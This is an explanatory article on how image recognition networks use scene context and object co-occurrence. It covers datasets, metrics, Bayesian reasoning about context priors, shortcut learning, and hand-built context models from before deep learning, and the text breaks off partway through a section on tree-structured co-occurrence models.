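# How scene context and object co-occurrence cause image recognition errors

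## What context is and how recognition systems come to use it

In image recognition, a computer names the objects in pictures. Since 2012, most image recognition programs have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs that people have labelled. A network learns what cows look like, but it also learns where cows usually stand and what is usually near them. This can lead to errors when a cow appears somewhere else.

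*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists the five most confident labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, gave to each of three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at a confidence of 0.99, followed by "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, none of the five labels named an animal; they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Another seaside picture got "mammal" but not "cow". The three photographs were hand-picked, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

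Networks can also make the opposite error and report an expected object that is absent from the picture. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network may label a lush, empty hillside "herd of grazing sheep". When an object is unexpected, a network may miss or misname it. In both cases, the network uses the surroundings as evidence about the object.

Those surroundings are the object's context: everything else in the image, including the background, the other objects, and the object's position and relative size. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 240 papers, collects definitions that include the season, the temperature and the time of day. It also counts knowledge from outside the image, such as the fact that a lion is unlikely on a city street. An object is congruent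 with a scene if it is usual there and incongruent if it is not.

### What the systems output and how researchers score it

A classifier takes a whole image and gives it one label, usually the top entry in a ranked list. The standard dataset for training and testing classifiers is ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The dataset's yearly public challenge used 1,000 of those categories. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the 2012 challenge had 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

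Each of these images has a single label, even if it shows several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple whose only official label is "strawberry". The challenge therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose official label is not among the five guesses, while top-1 error considers only the first guess. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person.

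A low error rate doesn't show whether the network recognised the cow or the pasture. In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge added a task in which the algorithm also had to draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues describe its purpose as testing whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object rather than its context. Because of this change, the organisers had to drop categories such as "New Zealand beach", which is nearly all context.

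A detector goes further by drawing a box around every object it finds and giving each box a label and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is right, researchers compare it with a box that a person drew and compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The usual threshold is 0.5. If an object measures 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws a 20-by-20 box that contains it, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25, so the detection fails.

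Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Both depend on the minimum confidence score a box needs to count, so researchers average precision over the levels of recall and call the result average precision, or AP. Suppose the test images contain four dogs and a detector returns five "dog" boxes. When the boxes are ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first dog, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth dog, which contributes 0. The average is about 0.69, or an AP of 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

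Context errors lower AP in different ways. Reporting a dog on an empty lawn lowers precision, missing a dog on a roof lowers recall, and labelling a dog "cat" lowers both, because it counts as a false cat and a missed dog. AP also falls when the system fails on blurred, tiny or half-hidden dogs, so a low AP doesn't prove that there is a context problem. A system can also have a context problem despite a high AP if the test images contain few incongruent objects.

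Most detector studies use COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and paid workers to outline 2.5 million objects in 91 categories. The first release included 80 of those categories. An average COCO image contains 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of the images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet's detection set, so COCO gives a network far more chances to learn which objects appear together.

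### Why training rewards context

During training, a classifier assigns each photograph a probability for every possible label. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends only on the output and the label, so it does not distinguish the pixels of a cow from the pixels of the grass around it.

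Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cows, 95 of them on grass, and 100 of camels, 5 of them on grass. A rule that ignores the animals and answers "cow" when there is grass and "camel" otherwise is right 95% of the time. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a model trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand does well in training but fails on a cow on sand. In practice, a network can use both the animal and the grass, relying on each as far as doing so lowers the training loss.

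Some regularities in photographs come from the world itself, since cows eat grass and people put keyboards in front of monitors. In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, Greene (2013) measured how strong such patterns are. She and three other observers labelled 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from bathrooms to mountains. A simple statistical classifier given only the list of objects in a photograph identified the kind of scene about as accurately as people did, and the 64 most informative objects were enough for its best performance. The same counts can also be used to guess which objects a given kind of scene contains.

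Greene also warns experimenters that how plausible an object seems in a scene can differ from how often it appears there in photographs. Psychologists have used a sandcastle as a congruent object for a beach, for example, yet most beaches have no sandcastle. A network trained on photographs can learn only from how often objects appear in them.

Photographers and dataset collectors also introduce patterns. People prefer to photograph subjects that are well lit and in the middle of the frame. A search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs, so Lin and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and found busier pictures. The co-occurrence counts in COCO therefore presumably depend on which searches they ran, as well as on how often the objects appear together in the world.

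### Kinds of context

The best-known list of relations between an object and its scene comes from psychology. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed five relations, illustrated each with a misplaced fire hydrant, and then tested how violations affect human observers.

| Relation | What normally holds | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | The hydrant floats in the air |
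| Interposition | A solid object hides what is behind it | The building in the background shows through the hydrant |
| Probability | Objects occur in some scenes and rarely in others | The hydrant is in a kitchen |
| Position | An object that belongs in a scene has usual places there | The hydrant sits on top of a mailbox in the street |
| Size | Objects have familiar sizes relative to one another | The hydrant is larger than a building |

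Support and interposition are physical relations, so a viewer can often tell that an object is floating without knowing what it is. Judging probability, position and size requires knowing that the object is, for example, a hydrant. The distinction is not strict, since a floating balloon violates none of these relations, as Biederman and colleagues concede. Size here means size relative to the other objects, not the area the object covers in the picture.

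Computer scientists often use a shorter list. *Contextual Relabelling of Detected Objects* (2019) follows an earlier survey in dividing context into semantic, scale and spatial types. Semantic context covers probability, such as a keyboard being more likely to lie beside a monitor than beside a fork. Scale context covers size, and spatial context covers support, interposition and position.

For neural networks, context can usefully be divided into texture, scene type, co-occurring objects and geometry. In a photograph of a cow in a field, the texture is that of the grass, the scene type is a pasture, and the co-occurring objects include a fence and other cows. The geometry includes the cow's hooves being on the ground and its height relative to the fence posts, which are shorter. An image can contain some of these kinds of context without the others. For example, a green carpet has roughly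 the right texture but is in the wrong scene, while a cowshed contains objects that usually appear with a cow but has no grass.

Biederman's probability relation covers scene type and, loosely interpreted, co-occurring objects, while support, position and size cover geometry. The scheme omits background texture because it describes scenes as people understand them. A network can use texture without that understanding, so a patch of green can raise the score for "cow" even if nothing inside the network represents a pasture. This complicates the experiments, because swapping a background usually changes both texture and scene type, and often accidentally disturbs the geometry.

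How useful context is also varies from picture to picture. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives several examples. The people beside a dog may be the only way to tell whose dog it is. The surroundings can help to identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. But a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa may be mistaken for a snow leopard.

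### How surroundings get into a network's features

A network can use context without being designed to. In a convolutional network, the dominant kind for most of the 2010s, each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer responds to nine neighbouring pixels. A 3-by-3 filter in the second layer responds to nine neighbouring outputs of the first, so it depends on a 5-by-5 area of the image. This area, called the receptive field, grows with depth.

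*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the general rule for the width of a receptive field. The width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's stride is the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Three 3-by-3 layers with a stride of 1 give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

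Real networks have many more layers. The receptive field is 195 pixels wide in a version of AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 challenge), 483 in the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 in Inception-v3. Beery and colleagues fed Inception-v3 images 299 pixels wide, so every feature in its last layer could in principle depend on every pixel.

A unit in a deep convolutional network can in principle use every pixel in its receptive field, but the pixels don't count equally. A pixel in the centre of the field can affect the result along many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along very few. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the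 full field grows in proportion to that number. In a network the paper describes, trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with real influence was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Nearby context should therefore affect such a network more than distant context. The widening during training fits the idea that surroundings are useful, but a wider field also helps with large objects, and the measurement doesn't show which of these explains it.

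For a classifier, the last step brings the distant regions back in. Many networks end with a grid of features, 7 by 7 for a typical input of 224 pixels, which they average into one list of numbers before computing the score for each label. Since the score is a weighted sum of those averages, it equals the mean of 49 local scores, one for each cell. Take a cow that fills 10 cells, each scoring 6 for "cow", and let each of the other 39 cells score 1 if it shows grass and −1 if it shows sand. The cow's total is (60 + 39)/49, about 2.0, on grass and (60 − 39)/49, about 0.4, on sand. The animal's own cells are the same in both pictures. (The numbers are invented, and in a real network the receptive fields would blur the cells into one another.)

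Vision transformers, which came into use around 2020, drop even the bias towards nearby pixels. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch with a weighted sum of information from all the patches, using weights computed from the patches' contents. From the first layer onwards, a patch on the cow's flank can therefore use information from grass in the far corner, though training determines how much it does so.

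Detectors can also take in context, even though they label a region rather than the whole picture. The region is normally a rectangle, so it usually includes some background. Lin and colleagues show an object with limbs that fills less than half of a tight box around it. Many detectors pool features from the whole rectangle, and those features also carry information from outside it through their receptive fields.

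In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) used a single image to show that a detector's label for an object can depend on surrounding pixels both inside and outside the object's bounding box. The detector, YOLOv3, had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed "zebra" when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". YOLOv3 takes its label from one cell of a feature grid and does not pool over the box, so both effects must have come through that cell's receptive field.

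The test used one picture, and neither black fill nor noise resembles a natural background. It shows that pixels outside the object can change its label, but not that the detector had learned anything about where cats are usually found. Rosenfeld and colleagues say the mixing can help when an object is too small or too hidden to identify from its own pixels, but can cause errors when the object is plainly visible.

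## What probability theory says about when context should be trusted

A network that uses context will sometimes be wrong about an object that does not fit its scene, but so will anyone who weighs the evidence correctly. Probability theory gives a rule for how much weight context deserves, which helps distinguish reasonable errors from unreasonable ones.

### The rule for combining appearance and context

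Suppose that a small grey object is either a computer mouse or a stone. Let A stand for the object's own pixels and C for its context. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the object is a mouse (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(mouse | A, C) / P(stone | A, C) = [P(A | mouse, C) / P(A | stone, C)] × [P(mouse | C) / P(stone | C)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, which is how many times more often such objects are mice than stones in this context. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence from appearance by how many times more probable these pixels are if the object is a mouse than if it is a stone. Their product is the posterior odds.

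Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, wrote the detection problem in this form. They pointed out that the likelihood ratio still depends on the context, because an object's lighting and pose can vary with its surroundings. A common simplification is to assume that appearance and context are independent given the label, so that mice on desks and mice on beaches have the same range of appearances. C then drops out of the likelihood ratio:

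posterior odds = likelihood ratio of the appearance × prior odds given the context

The assumption is rarely exactly true, since a stone on a beach may be wet or half buried. The rule is still a good guide if such differences are small compared with the difference between a stone and a mouse.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a version of the rule for two predictors, one using only appearance and the other only context. The rule adds their log-odds, then subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency once, because the sum counts that frequency twice. Suppose that mice make up 10% of small grey objects, and that appearance alone and context alone each raise the probability to 50%. Each predictor then gives odds of 1, and the overall odds are 1/9, so the combined odds are 1 × 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9, or a probability of 90%. Averaging the two predictions would give only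 50%.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical collection of photographs, half show desks and half show beaches, and each contains one small grey object. The object is a mouse in 95% of the desk photographs and 5% of the beach photographs, so the prior odds of a mouse are 19 on a desk and 1/19 on a beach. The photographs are blurred, so the object's pixels indicate the right label only 80% of the time, whatever the object and the scene. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of the label the pixels indicate.

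If an object on a desk looks like a stone, the odds that it is a mouse are 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75, a probability of 83%, so the best answer is "mouse". Likewise, if an object on a beach looks like a mouse, the best answer is "stone". The best rule therefore ignores the object's appearance and uses only the scene, which gives the right answer 95% of the time.

If the photographs are sharper and the pixels indicate the right label 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 99, and the odds that a stone-like object on a desk is a mouse fall to 19/99, a probability of 16%. The best rule is then to go by appearance, even for objects that are out of place.

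| Appearance evidence | Rule | Accuracy in the collection | Accuracy on out-of-place objects | Accuracy if objects are placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Follow context | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time | Follow appearance | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right 99% of the time | Follow context | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Right 99% of the time | Follow appearance | 99% | 99% | 99% |

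Real collections contain both blurred and sharp photographs. If each kind makes up half the collection, the best rule follows context on the blurred ones and appearance on the sharp ones. This rule is 97% accurate overall, 99.5% on congruent objects and 49.5% on incongruent ones. A 50-point gap between the two can therefore arise without any mistake in the reasoning.

### Which errors a correct prior excuses

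In the mixed collection, the best rule misclassifies every blurred incongruent object but only 1% of the sharp ones. Errors on small, blurred or partly hidden objects are therefore consistent with using a correct prior, but frequent errors on large, clear ones are not.

Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition* (2007), illustrate the excusable kind with a blurred street scene. Observers report a car and a pedestrian, but the "pedestrian" is the car's shape turned through 90 degrees. A car standing on end is so rare in a street that "pedestrian" is the better guess. Torralba and Sinha had used the same demonstration, and they reported that observers recognised the rotated car once the blur was gone. (Context also affects people more when objects are small.)

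A picture that is clear to a person may still give a network weak evidence if the network never learned what the object looks like. One check is to crop the picture to the object and run the same network on the crop. If the network also fails on the crop, its evidence from the object's appearance is weak. If it classifies the crop correctly and confidently but gets the whole picture wrong, the surroundings outweighed good evidence.

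Janouskova and colleagues show both outcomes with CLIP, a network that matches images to written labels. CLIP's top label for a tight crop of a car was "plug", at 46%, but for the whole picture it was "car", at 80%. For another picture, the top label was "apple", at 99%, for the crop and "tennis ball", at 89%, for the whole picture. Under the rule, the surroundings in this second picture shifted the odds by a factor of about 800 or more, from at least 99 to 1 for the apple to at least 8 to 1 for the tennis ball.

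Whether a factor of 800 is too large depends on how often apples and tennis balls appear in scenes like that one. It also depends on whether the network is calibrated, meaning that, for instance, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Many modern networks are not calibrated. The two pictures and their alternative labels were specifically chosen, so they illustrate the check but don't show how often either outcome occurs.

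### A prior from the wrong photographs

A system can apply the rule correctly and still do badly if its prior is wrong. Suppose 95% of the objects in the desk photographs are mice, but only 70% of those on real desks are, and the imbalance is reversed on beaches. A network that learned from the blurred photographs will follow context and be right 70% of the time on real scenes. Following appearance would have been right 80% of the time, because the true prior odds are only 70/30, or 2.3, less than the likelihood ratio of 4.

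The prior can also change when a network is used in a new place. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this without retraining the network, by dividing out the old prior and multiplying in the new one. In the worked example, the network's odds of 4.75 for a mouse are based on prior odds of 19. If a mouse and a stone are now equally likely, the new prior odds are 1, and the corrected odds are 4.75 × 1/19 = 0.25, an 80% probability of a stone.

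Sun and colleagues estimate the new prior from unlabelled images taken where the system will be used. They start with the old proportions of each combination of label and context, use them to compute the probability of each combination for every image, average these probabilities across images to get new proportions, and repeat. The method needs calibrated probabilities and training images labelled with both class and context. It also assumes that objects with a given label in a given context look the same as before.

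They tested it on chest X-rays from a collection of 224,316, with the patient's sex as the context and fluid around the lungs as the label. Sex and diagnosis were strongly correlated in the training images. The test sets covered 21 mixtures, ranging from a strong correlation in one direction to a strong one in the other. An ordinary model's accuracy fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the training data, while the accuracy of models built to ignore sex stayed level. The adapted model did better than both, except where sex and diagnosis were unrelated and a prior could not help.

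*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a starker case with artificial data. One cue was right 75% of the time in every data set. A second cue was right 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in another, but only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network relied on the second cue and scored 9.9%. A method that used only the stable cue scored 74.9%. The paper's method used the stable cue's imperfect answers as provisional labels, learned from them that the second cue was now usually wrong, and scored 89.2%. The best possible score was 90%, because reversing a cue that is wrong 90% of the time gives the right answer 90% of the time. The paper also reports 88.6% on data that violated the independence assumption, though perhaps only weakly.

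Both methods need a batch of images from the new setting, because one image gives almost no evidence about a change in the prior. They therefore cannot help with a single picture of a mouse left on a beach.

### Context counted twice

The rule also fails if the "appearance" evidence already contains context, which can easily happen because the features a network computes for an object usually depend on the pixels around it. Suppose a network has processed a whole sharp photograph of a stone on a desk and arrived at the correct odds for a mouse, 19/99. If an engineer adds a separate context module that multiplies the odds by 19 again, they become 361/99, or about 3.6. The system then assigns "mouse" a probability of 78%, although the stone is in plain view. Treating a monitor and a keyboard as independent clues would be a similar mistake, since both mostly indicate a desk.

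Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, looked for this effect in photographs of fungi with records of the habitat, the month and the substrate (the material the fungus grew on). They used each record as a prior to reweight a network's predictions. Whole photographs already show some of the habitat, so the prior should help more when the network sees only a crop of the fungus. Adding the habitat raised mean accuracy by 3.8 points for whole photographs and 4.2 for crops, and adding the month raised it by 1.7 and 1.8. The substrate helped slightly more with whole photographs, raising accuracy by 1.9 points compared with 1.8 for crops. Double counting seems to have done little harm here, though crops also contain some background, which would shrink the difference.

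### Context as a shortcut

Researchers disagree about what a network should do with context. Geirhos and colleagues consider reliance on it a fault to remove, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* treats it as an example of a shortcut. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on systematically different data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy was high on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes moved. An ordinary test set can't expose such a rule, because rules based on position and on shape would score equally well on it.

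Developers also seldom know the prior in the places where others will use their system. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* cites a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scans, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia. That rate served as a prior, which was useless at hospitals whose rates the network had never learned.

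Relying on context during training may also weaken the evidence a network can draw from an object's appearance. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual training penalty encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A network that can separate cows from camels by the grass may never learn much about cows. Its evidence is then weak even for a large, clear cow on a beach. Given what it has learned, such a network can do no better than follow the prior, but it learned so little because it relied on context. This seems the best argument against excusing context errors on the grounds that the evidence was weak.

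Work on "spurious correlations", associations that may not hold elsewhere, often aims for equal accuracy across all combinations of label and context. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adjust a network's scores during training and show that this is equivalent to maximising accuracy with every combination weighted equally. For mice and stones, the combinations would be the four pairings of object and scene. Equal weights set the prior odds to 1, so the best rule relies on appearance alone, however blurred the picture is.

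### Context as a rational prior

Oliva and Torralba defend using context because the links between objects and scenes are real and an object's own features are sometimes too poor to identify it. Torralba and Sinha call context mandatory for reliable recognition because distance, shadow and occlusion often degrade the view. In the worked example with blurred pictures, ignoring context raises the error rate from 5% to 20%.

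A patient who tests positive on a good test may still be unlikely to have the disease if it is rare among people of the same background. Sun and colleagues use this example to argue that supposedly spurious features can carry valuable prior information. The pneumonia network used the same kind of information. They argue that it failed because it applied an old prior in a new hospital, and that the remedy is to update the prior.

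Evidence from photographs supports the claim that context is often needed. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of its test images correctly. An image counted if a network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a background from a random class. Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so the true share may be lower.

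Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, apply the same idea to vision-language models. They suggest that a model misses an unexpected object, or reports an expected one that is absent, when the evidence from the object's region is weak and the prior from the scene is strong. They also suggest that training that rewards guessing over admitting doubt pushes models towards the prior. Their test picks unexpected objects from those that cover less than the median area in each image, so weak evidence is a plausible explanation. It is less plausible for the train that GPT-5 missed in an office, because they describe that train as "prominent".

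Researchers also disagree about whether context changes perception at all. According to Oliva and Torralba, the psychologists Hollingworth and Henderson argued that a scene biases people towards certain answers without changing how they perceive the object. The simplified Bayesian rule is compatible with this view, because in that rule context shifts the odds but not how much mice look like stones. An effect on perception would belong in the likelihood ratio, which can depend on context in the exact equation.

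### Context as useful but wrongly weighted

Janouskova and colleagues take a position between these two. They object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation, but they agree that standard networks rely on backgrounds too much. They compared a network's accuracy on whole pictures, its accuracy on automatic crops of the object, and the accuracy of a method that chooses between the two predictions based on confidence.

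For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, cropping hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (82.4% to 82.2%). On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier networks had misclassified them, cropping raised accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0%. The combined method scored 83.4% on ordinary pictures and 25.6% on ImageNet-A. For SigLIP2, a newer network trained on images with text, cropping lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82.1% to 77.2%, and the combined method brought it back up to 82.4%. On ImageNet-A, the combined method scored 65.9%, compared with 60.9% for whole pictures.

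These results suggest that the networks had useful evidence from the object's appearance but gave it too little weight. However, cropping also enlarges the object, which can help for reasons unrelated to context. On ObjectNet, a set with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints, cropping to the object raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 13.6 points, while trimming the edges of every picture raised it by 11.8. On ImageNet-A, trimming added 3.4 points out of a possible 19.6, so enlargement explains much less of the gain there. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the combined method's gain also comes from averaging out errors between two predictions.

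### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about goals, which experiments cannot resolve. When pictures are blurred and 5% of objects are out of place, following context gives the best average accuracy, 95% against 80% for following appearance. Anyone who cares about the worst-served group will prefer to follow appearance, which scores 80% on out-of-place objects where context scores 0%. The two rules have the same average accuracy when 20% of objects are out of place. At 5%, following appearance is still better if a mistake about an out-of-place object is more than 4.75 times as harmful as a mistake about an ordinary one. Failing to recognize a child on a motorway could easily be that harmful, but a mistake in a photo album probably isn't.

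Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of their objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a serious weakness if an adversary is choosing backgrounds to cause errors, but we can infer little from it about the error rate in ordinary photographs.

The choice of test set can also hide the benefits of context. Waterbirds is a popular benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. According to Sun and colleagues, the most common pairing of bird and background makes up 73% of the training pictures but only 39% of the test pictures. Janouskova and colleagues found that cropping to the bird raised accuracy on the worst group from 88.5% to 92.1%, and total accuracy from 94.0% to 96.3%. This test could not show much harm from removing context, because the test set had already removed most of the information in the background.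 A fair comparison also needs pictures of objects in their usual settings.

Experiments can test the remaining disagreements. If networks use context as a rational prior, their errors on incongruent objects should become rare as the objects get larger and clearer, and hiding the background should reduce accuracy most when objects are small. If context has kept networks from learning what objects look like, they should also fail on clear crops of the objects, and retraining without the association between object and context should improve their accuracy on those crops. If networks have learned what objects look like but give that evidence the wrong weight, they should succeed on the crops and fail on the whole pictures, and correcting the weight should help without retraining.

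The most direct test would measure how much weight a network gives to context. Researchers could compare a calibrated network's odds for a crop with its odds for the whole picture to work out the factor contributed by the surroundings, as in the apple example. They could then compare that factor with how often the two objects occur in such scenes, using photographs that were not collected by searching for those objects.

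## Hand-built context models in object detection before deep learning

Before deep learning, engineers usually added the prior from context to a finished detector as separate software. A typical detector of the late 2000s slid a rectangular window across the picture at many positions and sizes, and scored each window for one category, such as "car", from the edges inside it. A system that looked for 107 kinds of object ran 107 of these detectors, and none used the others' results.

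Object detectors often produced labels that made no sense together. *A Tree-Based Context Model for Object Recognition* (Choi, Torralba and Willsky, 2012) shows a picture whose six most confident detections mixed indoor and outdoor objects. Each window may have looked enough like its label, but objects such as desks and roads rarely appear in the same photograph.

Judging windows separately also caused errors within a category. One car triggers detections in several overlapping windows, so designers added a rule that keeps the highest-scoring window and deletes the ones that overlap it. In *Discriminative models for multi-class object layout*, Desai, Ramanan and Fowlkes (2009) point out that such a rule can fail when the objects themselves overlap, as people in a crowd do.

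### Context from the whole picture

The simplest source of context is the general look of the picture. In 2001 Oliva and Torralba introduced a summary of it, later known as the gist. *Scenes vs. Objects*, by Rabinovich and Belongie, describes computing it with filters that respond to edges and texture at eight orientations and four scales. The computer averages the strength of each filter's response within each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. That gives 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers, which a standard compression step reduces to 80.

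Torralba used the gist to predict whether an object was present, and where, without running a detector. An object's vertical position is easier to predict than its horizontal position. The sky is usually at the top of a photograph and the floor at the bottom, but a car can be anywhere along a street.

One common design uses the gist to choose a type of scene, then favours the objects that belong there. Rabinovich and Belongie warn that a wrong choice of scene makes the true labels hard to recover, and they suggest considering several scenes. Suppose the gist gives a 60% chance of a kitchen and a 40% chance of an office, and computers appear in 5% of kitchens and 90% of offices. A system that commits to "kitchen" uses a prior of 5% for a computer, while one that averages over both scenes uses 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90% = 39%.

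### Context from the other objects

Another approach skips the scene and compares the objects' labels with one another. In 2007 Rabinovich, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Objects in Context*, did this with a conditional random field, a model that assigns a probability to a complete set of labels. Their system cut a picture into segments, and a classifier gave each segment S a probability for every label c on the basis of appearance. The probability of a full labelling was then proportional to

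p(c₁ | S₁) × … × p(cₖ | Sₖ) × exp(sum of φ(cᵢ, cⱼ) over the pairs of segments)

The number φ is high for two labels that often appear in the same training photographs. In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels the objects in an image as a person, a tennis racket, a tennis court and a lemon. Suppose that, based on appearance alone, the yellow object has a 60% chance of being a lemon and a 40% chance of being a tennis ball. Suppose also that replacing "lemon" with "tennis ball" raises the sum by 1, because "tennis ball" fits the other labels better. This multiplies the odds of "tennis ball" by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability to 64%.

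Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 68.4% on MSRC, a small collection of labelled photographs, and from 61.8% to 74.2% on PASCAL, the standard 20-category detection benchmark of the time. These gains are large partly because the appearance classifier was weak; for example, it ignored colour. The model also replaced some correct labels, including a "building" and some "grass", with wrong ones that fitted the training counts better.

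Rabinovich and colleagues also took φ from Google Sets, a service that listed items related to a few examples and was independent of both photo collections. Accuracy with this source reached 58.1% on MSRC but only 63.4% on PASCAL. Most of the PASCAL gain therefore depended on counts from PASCAL's own training pictures. Some of that gain may reflect a prior peculiar to the collection, but Google Sets also gave only a yes or no for each pair, which is much cruder than a count.

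Co-occurrence statistics don't record where the objects are. Galleguillos, Rabinovich and Belongie added position in *Object Categorization using Co-Occurrence, Location and Appearance* by describing each pair of objects with three numbers: the difference in height between their centres and, for each object, the share that the other overlaps. They grouped the pairs into four clusters, which turned out to correspond to above, below, inside and around. The model could then learn that sky is usually above grass.

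Accuracy improved by 1 to 8 points on about half of the 21 MSRC categories, but the average rose only from about 67% to 68%. On PASCAL, accuracy improved on only three categories. It rose from 28% to 42% on boats and fell from 18% to 14% on birds.

Rabinovich and Belongie compared this system, which they had helped to build, with a gist-based one on 560 street and office photographs. Their system found 70.9% of the objects, and the gist system found 27.2%. They concede that this comparison does not isolate the effect of context, because the two systems also used different classifiers and divided up the picture differently. Comparing the gist system with its own detector alone is more informative. At a more permissive setting, the full gist system found 63.2% of the objects and the detector alone found 61.4%, both with about 40 false alarms per image and category. The difference was not statistically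 significant, so the gist added little there.

In *Learning Spatial Context*, Heitz and Koller (2008) detected objects with the help of "stuff", regions such as sea, sky and road that have a texture but no definite shape. Their method grouped these regions automatically and combined them with a sliding-window detector, so it could use an unlabelled patch of road as evidence for a car.

Desai and colleagues labelled all the windows of a picture together. The score of a labelling was the sum of the detector scores plus a learned weight for every pair of labelled windows. The weight depended on the two categories and on spatial relations such as above, below, next to and far. Finding the best labelling exactly is impractical, so the program started with every window marked as background and accepted the one that raised the total most. It then updated the other windows' scores. Accepting a bicycle,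 for instance, could raise the score of a window showing a person just above it. The program repeated these steps until every further addition would lower the total.

On PASCAL, this raised the AP for bottles from 25.7 to 29.4 and lowered it for cats from 15.1 to 12.4. The same weights also replaced the earlier rule for removing overlapping windows, so context between categories accounts for only part of these changes.

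Felzenszwalb and colleagues used a simpler method, which Choi and colleagues later compared with their own. It trains one extra classifier per category to rescore each window. The classifier takes the window's original score, its location, and the highest score for each category anywhere in the picture. With 107 categories, the input is 112 numbers per window. The method needs no theory of scenes, but it produces only a new score, not a probability for any particular pair of objects.

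### The tree model

Choi, Lim and colleagues, in *Exploiting Hierarchical Context on a Large Database of Object Categories*, brought most of these sources together in 2010, and the 2012 paper refined the result. For each category i, the model has a variable bᵢ that equals 1 if the picture contains such an object and 0 if it doesn't. With 107 categories there are 5,671 pairs, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand photographs. The model keeps only 106 links, which connect the categories in a tree. Each category except the root has one parent, and the probability of a whole set of objects is

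p(b) = p(b_root) × ∏ p(bᵢ | b_parent(i))

where the product runs over every category but the root.

The Chow-Liu algorithm, which dates from 1968, chooses the links. It first computes the mutual information of every pair of categories, which measures how much knowing whether one is present tells you about the other:

I(i, j) = Σ p(bᵢ, bⱼ) log [p(bᵢ, bⱼ) / (p(bᵢ) p(bⱼ))]

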